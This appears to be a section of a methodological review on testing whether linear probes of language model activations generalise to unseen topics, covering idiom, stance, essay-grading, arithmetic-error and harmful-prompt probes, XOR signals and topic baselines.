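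The idioms themselves could also explain the gap. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher divided the data by sentence, so the same phrase can appear in both the training and test sets. They measured how evenly each phrase is spread over the topics, on a scale from 0 (all in one topic) to 1 (perfectly even). The labels scored above 0.8, while the phrases averaged 0.39. Holding out a topic therefore also holds out many of the phrases that are common in it. A probe could score well on seen topics by learning that "blow the whistle" is nearly always idiomatic, and lose that advantage on other topics. Its scores would then fall even if it never used the subject matter of the sentence. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher acknowledge the overlap and cite their earlier work, in which scores also fell on unfamiliar phrases.

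Dataset size may matter too. With 50 topics, the average topic has 51 sentences in the idiom data and 2,400 in the swapped-word data. About 41 of the 51 are available for training, and only about nine of those are literal. A probe trained on so few examples is more likely to learn chance patterns within a topic. They also ran eight standard tasks, such as tense and the number of the subject, each with more than 50,000 sentences. At BERT's best layer for each task, the gaps were between 1.3 and 4.8 points. The idiom dataset, the only small one, had by far the largest gap. Cutting the large datasets to 2,566 sentences and repeating the procedure would show how much of the difference comes from size.

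They also concluded that tasks in which topic matters little are harder for these models. The correlation behind this conclusion is 0.28 for BERT and 0.33 for RoBERTa, but with ten tasks it would need to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. Their own control task is a counterexample, since topic hardly helps with swapped words and BERT scores 0.945 on them.

### Grammar, names and opinions

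Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, compared the two kinds of split using topics a reader would recognise. Their main dataset has 25,492 arguments on eight controversies, including gun control, nuclear energy and the legalisation of marijuana. Each argument's topic is the search query that the dataset's collectors used to find it.

Each kind of split had three folds. In the cross-topic version, the training, development and test sets contained different topics, and each topic appeared in a test set exactly once. Having separate development topics made it possible to choose when to stop training without looking at the test topics. The in-topic version distributed arguments at random but gave each set the same number of items as its cross-topic counterpart.

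Linear probes on seven language models and GloVe were then tested on four tasks: naming the grammatical relation between two words, naming a word's part of speech, classifying names and numbers (as a person, an organisation, a sum of money and so on), and telling whether an argument was for its topic, against it or neutral. A repeat of the experiment used 51,284 tweets about five financial topics. Results are given as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 score combines the share of its cases that the probe finds with the share of the probe's guesses of that label that are right.

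| Task | Change on new topics, arguments | Change on new topics, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Part of speech | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Names and numbers | −4.5 | −0.9 |
| For, against or neutral | −11.0 | −9.5 |

In these results, grammar probes hardly depend on the topic, while opinion probes depend on it heavily. This makes sense because the same word can signal support on one topic and opposition on another. An argument for banning guns supports gun control, but an argument for banning nuclear plants opposes nuclear energy. On arguments from held-out topics, most of the opinion probes still scored between 38 and 46, compared with 33 at most for guessing the three labels at random.

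New vocabulary accounts for part of the gap in classifying names. In the in-topic test sets, 35% of the names and numbers were absent from the training set, compared with 40% or 49% in the cross-topic sets (the paper gives both figures). Probes scored five or six points lower on these unseen items than on the whole set. Even at 49%, the extra unseen items would account for only about one point of the 4.5-point gap. The rest must come from seen and unseen items both getting harder, or from the different mix of names in each topic.

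The choice of split also changes which model looks best. Among the smaller models, BART had the highest in-topic score for opinions, 60.8, but its cross-topic score of 44.4 was below those of ALBERT and DeBERTa. Larger models scored higher in-topic without a matching improvement on new topics. Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters scored 66.8 in-topic but 44.2 cross-topic, about the same as BART. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 50.4 cross-topic when trained on data with duplicate texts removed, compared with 41.6 for the ordinary version.

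Waldis and colleagues suggest that varied training objectives and certain architectural features make a model's activations more robust, but they note that they can't establish causes without training new models. The ranking of models by gap is too unstable across the two datasets to be much evidence for this. GPT-2 had the largest average gap on arguments (5.6 points) but a moderate one on tweets (2.4), while ALBERT's gap rose from 4.6 on arguments to 7.0 on tweets, where it was the largest. ELECTRA, however, had the smallest gap on arguments and no loss on tweets.

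### Holding out whole corpora

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, studied how well people write in a foreign language, a property closely tied to subject matter. They trained probes to grade 6,049 learners' essays from nine corpora in seven languages. The grades followed the Common European Framework, a scale of six levels from A1 (beginner) to C2, with the top two levels merged.

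Exams link an essay's topic to its level because examiners choose prompts to suit each exam. Essays from the same exam therefore cover similar topics and are often at similar levels. In one corpus of 488 English essays, all answering the same prompt, 76% are at B2 or above. In the Italian corpus, 96% are at A2 or B1.

The study tested five types of probe on seven embedding models (language models that turn a text into a single vector) with 0.3 billion to 8 billion parameters. It measured agreement with the human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. This measure weights each error by the square of its distance, so mistaking the lowest level for the highest counts 16 times as much as missing by one level. With a random split that kept the proportion of each level the same in the training and test sets, the average kappa over all models,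 layers and probe types was 0.587. When the test set was a whole corpus left out of training, the average was 0.379, more than a third lower.

A simple classifier that used only essay length, sentence length and word length scored 0.446 on the random split and 0.336 on held-out corpora, so the probes' average lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The paper's counts imply that a predictor that assigned every essay the average level of its corpus, rounded to the nearest level, would get a kappa of about 0.23. That is well below the probes' average of 0.587 on the random split, though a predictor that also used the prompts within each corpus could score higher.

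Topic doesn't account for all of the fall. Five of the nine corpora are the only ones in their language, so holding out any of these also removes its language from training. Grading also differs between corpora. One uses the average of three raters, another uses the level of the course a learner attended, and a third uses a ranking by 37 judges. Kappa also tends to be lower when the test essays cover a narrow range of levels, as in the Italian corpus, even if the errors are no bigger.

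Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan cite a study by Chi and colleagues that comes closer to isolating the effect of topic, because it held out whole essay prompts and used only essays by American students. Its probes still reached a kappa of about 0.67. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the result suggests that probes can still grade essays on new prompts when the language and the population of writers stay the same.

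The choice of layer also mattered more on held-out corpora. For one probe type on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the best layer scored 0.726 on the random split, compared with an average of 0.658 over all layers. On held-out corpora, the best layer scored 0.512 and the average was 0.396. Scores on the held-out corpora were much less stable across layers, so a researcher who chose a layer without looking at those corpora should expect a score below 0.512.

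### When grouping changes little

Some probe scores barely change when related items are kept in the same fold. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted wrong intermediate results into chains of arithmetic and trained probes to detect them. They made 1,400 chains from 500 base problems, with correct and corrupted versions of each. A random split could put versions of one problem on both sides, so they repeated the test with every version of a problem in the same fold. AUROC was originally above 0.99 for all five model variants, and it changed by at most 0.003.

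This means the high scores can't come from recognizing individual problems. It doesn't test the probes on new kinds of problem, though the paper claims that no template crosses the split. A program generated the 500 problems from only 12 templates, about 42 problems each, so nearly every template must appear in every fold. The equivalent of a topic-held-out split would have been to hold out whole templates. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the layer was chosen using the grouped folds or the random ones, but with scores this close to 1, the choice can't have made much difference.

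Goel and colleagues also ran a harder test, training on four types of error, such as a result that is off by one or ten times too large, and testing on a fifth. AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every held-out type and every model. This is better evidence of a general signal than the grouped split, although the problems still came from the same templates.

In Wang's study of financial questions, one of the two datasets has 1,138 questions about 278 documents, or about four per document. Splitting by question instead of by document raised AUROC by up to 0.03. With documents kept together, the probes scored between 0.73 and 0.79, while a probe on a copy of one model with random, untrained weights reached 0.625 by using surface features of the text. A trained model therefore adds only 0.10 to 0.16, and an error of 0.03 would be a substantial part of that. This comparison is rough because Wang measured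 the random copy on the other dataset.

Training on one of the datasets and testing on the other lowered scores by between 0.07 and 0.16. Both datasets consist of questions about company filings, but the questions in one require several steps of calculation, while those in the other mostly require looking up a number in a table. The type of question could therefore explain the drop as easily as the subject.

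### Few topics and wide variance

Most datasets have few topics, which limits the precision of any topic-held-out score. Suppose a probe's true accuracy on new topics averages 75%, with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 10 points between topics. With $K$ held-out topics and $m$ test items in each, the standard error of the average is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25/m}{K}}$$

Ten topics with 100 messages each give a standard error of 3.4 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 83%. Collecting ten times as many messages on the same topics only reduces the standard error to 3.2, while doubling the number of topics reduces it to 2.4. The formula treats the ten scores as independent, but in leave-one-topic-out any two probes share eight of their nine training topics, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat larger. Running each probe with several random seeds,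 as Waldis and colleagues did, averages out training noise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having few topics.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, give an extreme example of the difference between the two kinds of variance. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. In five-fold cross-validation with random folds, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998, with a standard deviation between folds of 0.0001. When they held out one dataset at a time, AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.92 for the five types of probe, and accuracy fell from over 99% to 77–81%. The scores varied widely, mostly depending on which dataset they held out.

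The first result's tiny standard deviation measures only how much the score changes with a different sample of prompts from the same 29 datasets. It could make the result look almost certain, but it doesn't measure the uncertainty about how the probe will do on a new dataset. Reporting the score for each held-out dataset separately would show how much performance varies between datasets and whether the probe fails completely on any of them.

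### Pooled and per-topic AUROC

A researcher who holds out one topic at a time can calculate AUROC within each topic and average the values, or pool the scores from all topics and calculate it once. The two results can differ greatly, because pooling also compares positive items from one topic with negative items from another.

In the helpline data, five topics are 80% urgent and five are 20% urgent. Suppose a probe ignores the message and outputs the share of urgent messages in its training set. It outputs 0.467 when the held-out topic is mostly urgent and 0.533 when the held-out topic is mostly non-urgent. Within every topic, all messages get the same score, so AUROC is 0.5. When the scores are pooled across topics, most urgent messages have the lower score and most non-urgent messages have the higher one, so AUROC is 0.20. Someone who saw only the pooled figure might think the probe had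 learned to score urgent messages lower than non-urgent ones.

Pooling can also hide a probe's failure to detect urgency within a topic. In the earlier example, the held-out topics are dentistry (80% urgent) and roofing (20% urgent). A probe that gives every dentistry message the same high score and every roofing message the same low score has an AUROC of 0.5 within each topic but 0.80 after pooling.

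The per-topic average is therefore the better measure of whether a probe detects the target property within a new topic. But a topic with five urgent and five non-urgent messages yields only 25 pairs, so its AUROC moves in steps of at least 0.02. AUROC is also undefined for a held-out dataset that contains only attacks, because the dataset has no negative items. A researcher can instead report the share of attacks that score above a threshold set on the training data.

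The average also doesn't show whether one alarm threshold would work for every topic. A probe may rank messages perfectly within each topic, as the toy probe did for medicine and plumbing, but score one topic so much higher than another that no single threshold works for both. To test for this, a researcher can hold out several topics at once, score them all with the same probe, and pool the scores. Any difference in score level between topics then comes from that probe, whereas pooling across folds mixes in differences between separately trained probes.

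### Topics that overlap

Topic labels rarely divide a dataset cleanly, as the two *X-Men* titles in Sawatphol and colleagues' authorship data showed. In the dataset of arguments, gun control and the death penalty are separate topics, but both involve murder, courts and deterrence. If a probe is trained on one and tested on the other, the test topic is only partly new.

A text can also belong to more than one topic. A message about a burst pipe flooding a fuse box concerns both plumbing and electrical faults. If it is labeled plumbing, it adds electrical vocabulary to the training set even when electrical faults are the held-out topic. Topic models give each text a weight on every topic. A researcher who assigns each text to its highest-weighted topic may separate two texts with nearly the same mixture, such as one that is 51% plumbing and another that is 49%.

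Leaving mixed texts out of both sets reduces the overlap, but the test then uses unusually pure examples. Researchers can also merge similar topics before splitting. The helpline's staff could combine plumbing, electrical faults and roofing into a buildings group, and medicine and dentistry into a health group. This makes each held-out group differ more from the training data, but ten topics might shrink to four groups, leaving only four observations to average. If there are enough topics to keep them separate, a researcher can instead measure how similar each held-out topic's vocabulary is to that of its nearest training topic, and check whether the probe's score falls as the similarity does.

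## What a drop on unseen topics proves

Researchers tend to draw one of two conclusions from a topic-held-out test, and both rest on premises that are often false. They conclude that the probe was relying on the topic if its score fell, or that it detects the target property if its score held.

### When the score falls

Written out, the argument from a lower score goes like this:

1. The probe scores lower on unseen topics than on seen ones.
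2. A probe that detected the target property would score equally well on both.
3. If a probe depends on anything other than the target property, it depends on the topic.
4. Therefore the probe was reading the topic.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes a more careful version of the argument from Levinstein and Herrmann, who studied probes for truth. The probes failed on statements containing "not", so Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned "some other feature that correlates well with truth on the training sets". They don't say what that feature is, so their conclusion depends only on the first two premises.

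Even the first premise can be wrong when there are few held-out topics, because a small drop may be ordinary variation between topics.

Researchers can also check the conclusion without new topics by measuring AUROC within each topic, where a predictor that uses only the topic scores 0.5. If a probe ranks urgent medical messages well above other medical messages, it must be using something besides the topic, which could be urgency or words such as "bleeding".

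In Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's idiom study, each score on seen topics came from within a single topic, so knowing the topic couldn't have helped, except through finer differences of subject or where the procedure had merged small topics. Most of the probes' success on seen topics must therefore have another source, such as the individual phrases. The nine-point gap is evidence that some of what the probes learned was specific to a topic, but not that BERT handles idioms mainly by identifying the topic.

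### Other causes of a drop

A shifted threshold is the easiest cause to check. Suppose a probe classifies messages as urgent if they score above 0, and on familiar topics urgent messages score about 2 and the others about −2. On gardening, a new topic, every score is 3 points lower, so urgent messages score about −1 and the others about −5. The probe classifies every gardening message as non-urgent, but its AUROC within gardening is still 1.

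Subtracting the new topic's average activation from each of its messages' activations removes the offset and needs no labels. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) centres its data this way and uses probes with no bias term. Centring works less well when nearly all of a topic's messages have the same label. If nearly all gardening messages are urgent, the average lies among the urgent ones, and so does the new threshold. A probe with a topic offset responds to topic, but it also ranks urgency correctly.

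A probe's accuracy may drop on a new topic because that topic is harder. Researchers can check this by training a fresh probe on part of the new topic, with as many examples as the old probe had, and testing it on the rest. If the old probe scores 85% on seen topics and 70% on gardening, while a fresh gardening probe scores 72%, then only two of the 15 points come from the change of topic between training and testing. The fresh probe's score serves as a ceiling for the old probe, and Marks and Tegmark report a similar ceiling for their truth probes, using logistic regression trained on the test dataset.

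If the fresh probe scores 85% instead, the old probe missed a signal that is there, and gardening isn't harder. One explanation is that the model encodes urgency differently in each topic. Probes trained separately on each topic would then have weights that point in different directions. Small datasets also produce different directions by chance, so the comparison needs a baseline, such as the difference between two probes trained on separate halves of one topic.

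Marks and Tegmark found an extreme case. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and statements of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite direction. In LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds separated along a common direction.

A probe that has only learned topic-specific words produces the same pattern of scores as one that has learned a topic-specific encoding of urgency. To tell them apart, researchers can rewrite urgent medical messages to remove "bleeding" and similar words while keeping the messages just as urgent. If the rewritten messages still score high, the probe wasn't relying on those words.

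The label may also mean something different in the new topic. Medical staff might mark a message urgent if waiting would cause harm, while billing staff mark it urgent if a deadline is near. A new probe trained on either set would do well on that set. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that each study defines a feature by its own dataset, so features that look identical may differ. To check for this problem, researchers can have the same people relabel a sample from both topics under one set of instructions. If the probe's performance no longer drops on the new topic, the difference in labeling caused the drop.

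Finally, the training data may have covered too few topics. Return to the earlier calculation in which urgency adds a common part $c$, of length 1, and a part $e_t$, of length 3, that is peculiar to each topic. With $K$ balanced training topics, the class-mean probe has squared length $1 + 9/K$. If each direction also carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected AUROC within a topic is:

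| Training topics | Seen topic | Unseen topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The common part is equally strong in every row. Training on more topics reduces the probe's weight on the parts peculiar to each topic, which lowers the score on seen topics and raises the score on unseen ones. A researcher can look for this pattern by adding training topics while keeping the total number of examples and the test topics fixed. If the probe relies on topic-specific words and there is no common part, the unseen score stays at 0.5 however many topics the training set has.

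### When the model combines the property with the topic

A probe can fall to chance on a new topic even when its training data covered only one topic. This happens if the model linearly encodes whether a text has the property or is on the new topic, but not both. This combination is called XOR ("exclusive or").

Let $p$ be 1 for an urgent message and −1 for any other, and let $t$ be 1 for medicine and −1 for plumbing. The product $pt$ is 1 for urgent medical messages and non-urgent plumbing messages, and −1 for the rest, so it contains the same information as the XOR of urgency and topic. Suppose one number in the activation is $p$ and another is $r\,pt$, where $r$ is the strength of the $pt$ signal relative to the $p$ signal.

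Now train a class-mean probe on medicine alone. Every training message has $t = 1$, so $p$ and $pt$ are identical and the data provide no way to tell them apart. The probe weights the two numbers in the ratio $1 : r$. Its score is therefore

$$(a+b)\,p \ \text{ on medicine}, \qquad (a-b)\,p \ \text{ on plumbing},$$

with $a = 1$ and $b = r^2$. If both numbers also carry random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the accuracies are:

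| $r$ | Score on medicine | Score on plumbing | Accuracy on medicine | Accuracy on plumbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $p$ | $p$ | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | $1.25p$ | $0.75p$ | 87% | 75% |
| 1 | $2p$ | 0 | 92% | 50% |
| 1.5 | $3.25p$ | $-1.25p$ | 96% | 24% |

Training on both topics removes the fault. With equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent messages in each topic, $pt$ has a mean of zero in both classes, so the probe puts no weight on it. Then $b$ is zero, and accuracy is 84% on both topics for every value of $r$. Accuracy on medicine goes down slightly because the probe no longer uses a cue that was valid there.

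Any difference between two topics in how a model encodes a property creates an XOR signal like the one in this example. If urgency moves the activation by $d_{\text{med}}$ in medicine and by $d_{\text{plumb}}$ in plumbing, the average of the two is the common direction, and half their difference is the XOR direction.

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, looked for such signals in a real model. He set out to refute Rohin Shah's suggestion that models often represent them, but ended up agreeing with him. Marks took statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B detected with almost perfect accuracy whether a text contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not", even though the model has no obvious use for that combination.

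A linear probe with access only to the two separate features can get at most three of the four combinations right, which is 75% accuracy if they are equally common. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probes no longer beat 75%, so accuracy above 75% seems to depend on something the model learned in training.

If the combinations were as strong as the plain features, a change in any feature that never varied in the training data could make a probe fail. The result was puzzling because probes should then fail almost everywhere, and they don't. Marks's own truth probe, trained on Alice's statements, worked well on Bob's, though transfer from statements without "not" to statements with it was worse.

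The most likely explanation is that the combined signals are weak. Marks used principal component analysis, which orders directions by how much the activations vary along them. "Not" appeared on the first direction and "Alice" on the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. Because $b$ is the square of $r$, a weak signal reduces the separation on a new topic only a little. If the XOR is a third as strong as the plain feature, the separation on the new topic is still 80% of that on the old one.

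*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) describes a mechanism that would make XOR readable but weak. Newgas trained a small network to compute, for every pair of 100 inputs, whether both were active. The neurons responded differently to each combination of two inputs, so a weighted sum of their outputs could reproduce any function of the two, including XOR. With the typical neuron outputs that Newgas lists, reading out XOR takes weights at least twice as large as reading out one input. A regularised probe avoids large weights when smaller ones are enough. It is unknown whether the same holds in a full language model.

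The replies to *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* give other reasons for caution. One commenter tried a similar test on another model, using Amazon reviews. Probes scored over 90% on both the name and the sentiment, but no higher than 75% on their XOR, a score that the plain features could explain. The commenter had low confidence in this result. Another commenter had found that probes on Pythia-70m, a very small model, beat 75% only at the last layer.

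The original dataset was also small, with 1,500 statements and their 1,500 negations, while each activation had 5,120 numbers. Some probes on the shuffled model scored below 50%. Marks attributed this to the random split, which skews the training and test sets in opposite directions when there are so few statements. If statements about India are true unusually often in the training set, they must be false unusually often in the test set. He repeated the experiment with 10,000 texts to check for this.

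The effect may not be present in a given model, so it makes sense to test for it directly. A researcher can train a linear probe to predict whether $pt$ is 1, using a dataset with equal numbers of all four combinations. Accuracy clearly above 75% on new messages means the combined signal is present. To see whether the signal is strong enough to cause the drop, the researcher can then compare the separation between urgent and non-urgent messages along its direction with that along the urgency direction.

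### Several causes at once

Real drops usually have more than one cause. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a drop into three parts. In one of its examples, a model that predicts whether people have jobs was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland.

Let $P$ be the training data and $Q$ the new data. $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ are the model's error rates on cases of kind $x$ in each. The two error rates are comparable only for kinds of case that occur in both datasets, so the method uses a shared mixture $S$, in which each kind's share is proportional to $\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$. The rise in error is then

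$$\big(E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]\big) + \big(E_S[R_Q]-E_S[R_P]\big) + \big(E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The first term measures the effect of harder but familiar cases, the second measures the effect of a changed relation between the inputs and the label, and the third measures the effect of cases that are rare or missing in training.

Suppose the helpline's messages come in three kinds:

| Kind of message | Share in training topics | Share in new topic | Error in training topics | Error in new topic |
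|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a deadline | 80% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Only describes the problem | 20% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Quotes a fault code | none | 20% | none | 50% |

The error rate rises from 10% in the training topics to 28% in the new one. On the shared mixture of two-thirds deadlines and one-third descriptions, the error would be 13.3% in the training topics and 16.7% in the new one. Of the 18-point rise, 3.3 points come from a larger share of harder familiar cases, another 3.3 from a changed relation between messages and labels, and 11.3 from messages that are new or more common than in the shared mixture. Collecting messages with fault codes would therefore help more than relabelling.

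The method is hard to apply to raw activations because it needs cases that could plausibly have come from either dataset. A classifier given the activations can often tell the topics apart almost perfectly, so there are hardly any such cases. Cai and colleagues allow a coarser description of each case, such as the three kinds of message here, but the size of each part then depends on the description chosen. The calculation also doesn't identify the cue that the probe used.

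### When the score holds

The opposite argument is shorter:

1. The probe scores as well on unseen topics as on seen ones.
2. Any cue other than the target property would stop predicting the label when the topic changed.
3. Therefore the probe detects the target property.

An equal score on unseen topics needs as much scrutiny as a lower one, because a drop of several points could go undetected when few topics are held out.

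The larger problem is that many cues do carry over to new topics. People in a hurry write short messages, whatever the topic. Suppose that in every topic 70% of urgent messages have fewer than 20 words, compared with 20% of the others, and that half the messages are urgent. A probe that measures only length would be 75% accurate on both the training topics and any held-out topic, so testing it on more topics would not reveal that it relies on length. An anxious tone could carry over in the same way. So could format, for example if every test question in a dataset were multiple choice and no ordinary request were.

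Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on text with no factual content, which ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, as ranked by a language model. The probe therefore learned to detect likelihood, without any labels for truth. It was still accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, because likely statements in that dataset were usually true (a correlation of 0.95). When "not" was added to the same statements, the correlation was −0.89, and probes trained this way did worse than chance on datasets with negative correlations like this one. Training a probe on cities and testing it only on Spanish vocabulary would not show whether it had learned likelihood instead of truth, because the two were also strongly correlated for cities (0.85).

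The clearest measurements of correlated cues come from images. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained linear probes on ResNet-50 to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, with 50 images containing the object and 50 without it. They then made a deliberately wrong probe for each object:

1. Run the ordinary horse probe on new images without horses.
2. Collect 50 that it wrongly labels as containing one.
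3. Train a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same images, half of which contain a horse.

The second probe was never trained on a horse. Probes of this kind still averaged 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The weights of the two probes, which the paper calls concept vectors, had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

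Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The 74% result shows that a probe can do well without examples of its concept. The cosine similarity is weaker evidence, because the second probe's training images were selected using the ordinary probe, which alone makes the two directions more similar. The false positives could also share real parts of the concept, as when a cow in a field resembles a horse in its legs as well as its surroundings.

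In a second experiment, they pasted the objects onto random backgrounds that didn't contain them, and the ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.551. Reliance on roads, grass and sky would explain the drop, and the paper's visualisations do show car probes responding to roads. But the pasted images are unnatural, and some objects cover as little as 1% of the picture, so the new images may just be harder. Even the best probe trained with object outlines reached only 0.607 on them. Training a new probe on pasted images would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty.

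The same kind of test is needed for the helpline's messages. To show that a probe detects urgency rather than length, a researcher has to change one while keeping the other fixed, for example by comparing urgent and routine messages of equal length.

### A failed probe and an absent representation

The claim "this probe does not detect urgency in gardening messages" is about one set of weights. Supporting it requires an AUROC close to 0.5 within gardening, labels that mean the same as in training, and enough messages. With 50 urgent and 50 non-urgent messages, a probe that scores messages at random will have an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of samples, so a weak but real signal could easily go unnoticed.

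One probe's failure on gardening messages is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent urgency in them, because the model could encode urgency in a way that the probe misses. In the XOR example, the probe trained on medicine scored 50% on plumbing even though one of the numbers in the activation was urgency itself. If a new probe trained on gardening messages succeeded without relying on a confounder, it would show that the model does represent urgency there.

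If the fresh probe fails too, the model may still encode the property in a form the probe can't use. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that accuracy is low both when a network hasn't learned a concept and when it encodes the concept non-linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear probe on that circle could separate the weekend from the working week, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, but it couldn't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days.

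A non-linear probe could find urgency where a linear one fails, but it may succeed by memorising its training set, as Millière notes, so it would need a control such as random labels. The search should also cover every layer and more than one token position, and it should include a property that the model is known to encode, such as the language of a message. If the same procedure can't find that property with the same number of examples, its failure to find urgency is only weak evidence that the model doesn't encode it.

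*Representation in large language models* argues that the failure of every attempted probe is strong though defeasible evidence that the information is absent. The strength of that evidence depends on which probes the researchers tried. The token vectors at the input still identify the words of the message, so a powerful enough decoder could work out the urgency from them as well as a human reader could. A search can show only that probes of a certain kind, at certain layers and positions, can't extract it.

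The model's behaviour is separate evidence. If the model reliably sorts gardening messages by urgency when asked, including those whose length and wording don't reveal it, then it computes urgency somewhere, at least in that setting. The probe may have been applied to the wrong activations, or the model may compute urgency only when a prompt asks for it. Running the probe again on activations from the sorting prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

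## Baselines that measure how much the topic alone explains

A topic baseline is a second predictor of the probe's target labels that uses only the topic or the words of each text. Researchers can use it even when their dataset has too few topics to hold any out. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model represents anything beyond the information given to the baseline.

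A probe and a topic baseline can be compared fairly only if they are trained and tested on the same texts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does this for probes that detect unsafe prompts. Its baselines use the same eight folds and the same kind of classifier as the probe, but replace the activations with simple text features. Three baselines count single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, or runs of three to five characters, and weight the counts by TF-IDF so that terms found in most texts count less. The fourth uses only text length. The study compares the probe with the best of the four, so the probe is less likely to look good merely because the baseline is weak.

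### What each baseline is given

| Baseline | What it is given | What it means if the probe does no better | What could still explain a better probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic label | The topic of each text | Topic is enough for this score | Finer differences of subject, or words peculiar to a topic |
| Word counts or TF-IDF | Which words occur and how often | Words are enough, in any order | Word order, context, combinations of words |
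| Static or sentence embeddings | Vectors from another model | Nothing shows that this model adds to them | Anything the other model captures less well, including topic |
| Input layer | The model's own token vectors, before it uses any context | Nothing shows that later layers add to them | Topic inferred from context |
| Randomly initialised copy | Activations from the same network with untrained weights | Nothing shows that training helped | Anything the network learned in training, including topic |
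| Shuffled labels | The real activations, with labels assigned at random | The score is no better than chance | Any real correlate of the label, including topic |

A topic baseline can underestimate how much topic explains if its labels are too coarse. In the first version of the helpline data, where topics are 80% or 20% urgent, predicting urgency from the topic label alone gives 80% accuracy. A probe that scores 85% may have learned only that messages about chest pain are more urgent than messages about prescriptions. That is also a difference in topic, but the baseline misses it because both kinds of message are labeled "medicine".

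A high score from a sentence embedding baseline doesn't show that topic alone explains the result, because the model that produces the embedding may represent urgency itself. Static word vectors such as GloVe are easier to interpret because they ignore context.

The input layer is a useful baseline only if the researcher averages over the tokens of the text. Many probes read the last token of the prompt, which is often the same for every text. Its input-layer vector is then also the same, so the baseline scores 0.5 whatever the topic. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, avoided this problem in a study of probes that detect whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The probes read the last position, but the input-layer baseline averaged over the whole text. The other baselines used character sequences, word sequences and 14 surface statistics such as sentence length, all tested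 on the same folds as the probes. The probes and the word sequences both separated the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked the texts in the wrong order.

An untrained network can do better than chance because it still gives every word its own vector, so the average activation partly reflects which words occurred. This probably explains the AUROC of 0.625 from the random network in Wang's study of financial questions. The input layer gave a similar score, between 0.62 and 0.67, while shuffled labels gave about 0.5. The random network's score may be slightly too high, since Wang tested it on an 800-question pilot that didn't keep questions about the same document together.

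A probe may still rely on topic even if it scores higher on a trained network than on a randomly initialized one. Only the trained network has information that "oncologist" and "chemotherapy" belong together, so part of its lead may come from representing topics better.

### When words do almost as well, and when they don't

If a word-count classifier scores almost as well as a probe that detects toxic text, word counts alone are enough to get close to the probe's score on that dataset. The probe may still use something other than insults, and two predictors with the same AUROC can make different mistakes. To find out whether the probe relies on insults, a researcher could test it on texts where insults and toxicity don't coincide, such as a polite threat or a news report that quotes a slur.

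A probe's result can be ambiguous even when it beats the baseline. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained three probes to predict whether a user's query needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. The Llama 3.1 8B probes got all three predictions right on 94.0% of 920 test queries, compared with 83.3% for a word-count classifier and 86.0% for the best text-only baseline.

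Another test used 220 queries with misleading wording. One query mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests that answering requires looking up live inventory, but the query already contains the requested number. The probes got all three labels right for 60.5% of these queries, compared with 38.6% for word counts. The probes' lead doubled on these queries, so they must use information that word counts miss.

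It is less clear whether that something is the requirement itself. GPT-5 wrote the misleading queries so that their wording would suggest a wrong label, which handicaps a word-count classifier. Half the training queries came from a collection in which some classes were associated with particular benchmarks and styles, and Choo and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out every stylistic shortcut. The probes' accuracy also fell by 34 points, so misleading wording affects them too.

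Words are sometimes part of the property being probed rather than a confounder. Choo and colleagues label a query as asking for a change only if it contains a verb that explicitly requests one, so "find a hotel" doesn't count even if the user plans to book one. A word baseline for this property partly measures the property itself. The same goes for toxicity, since insulting words are examples of toxic language.

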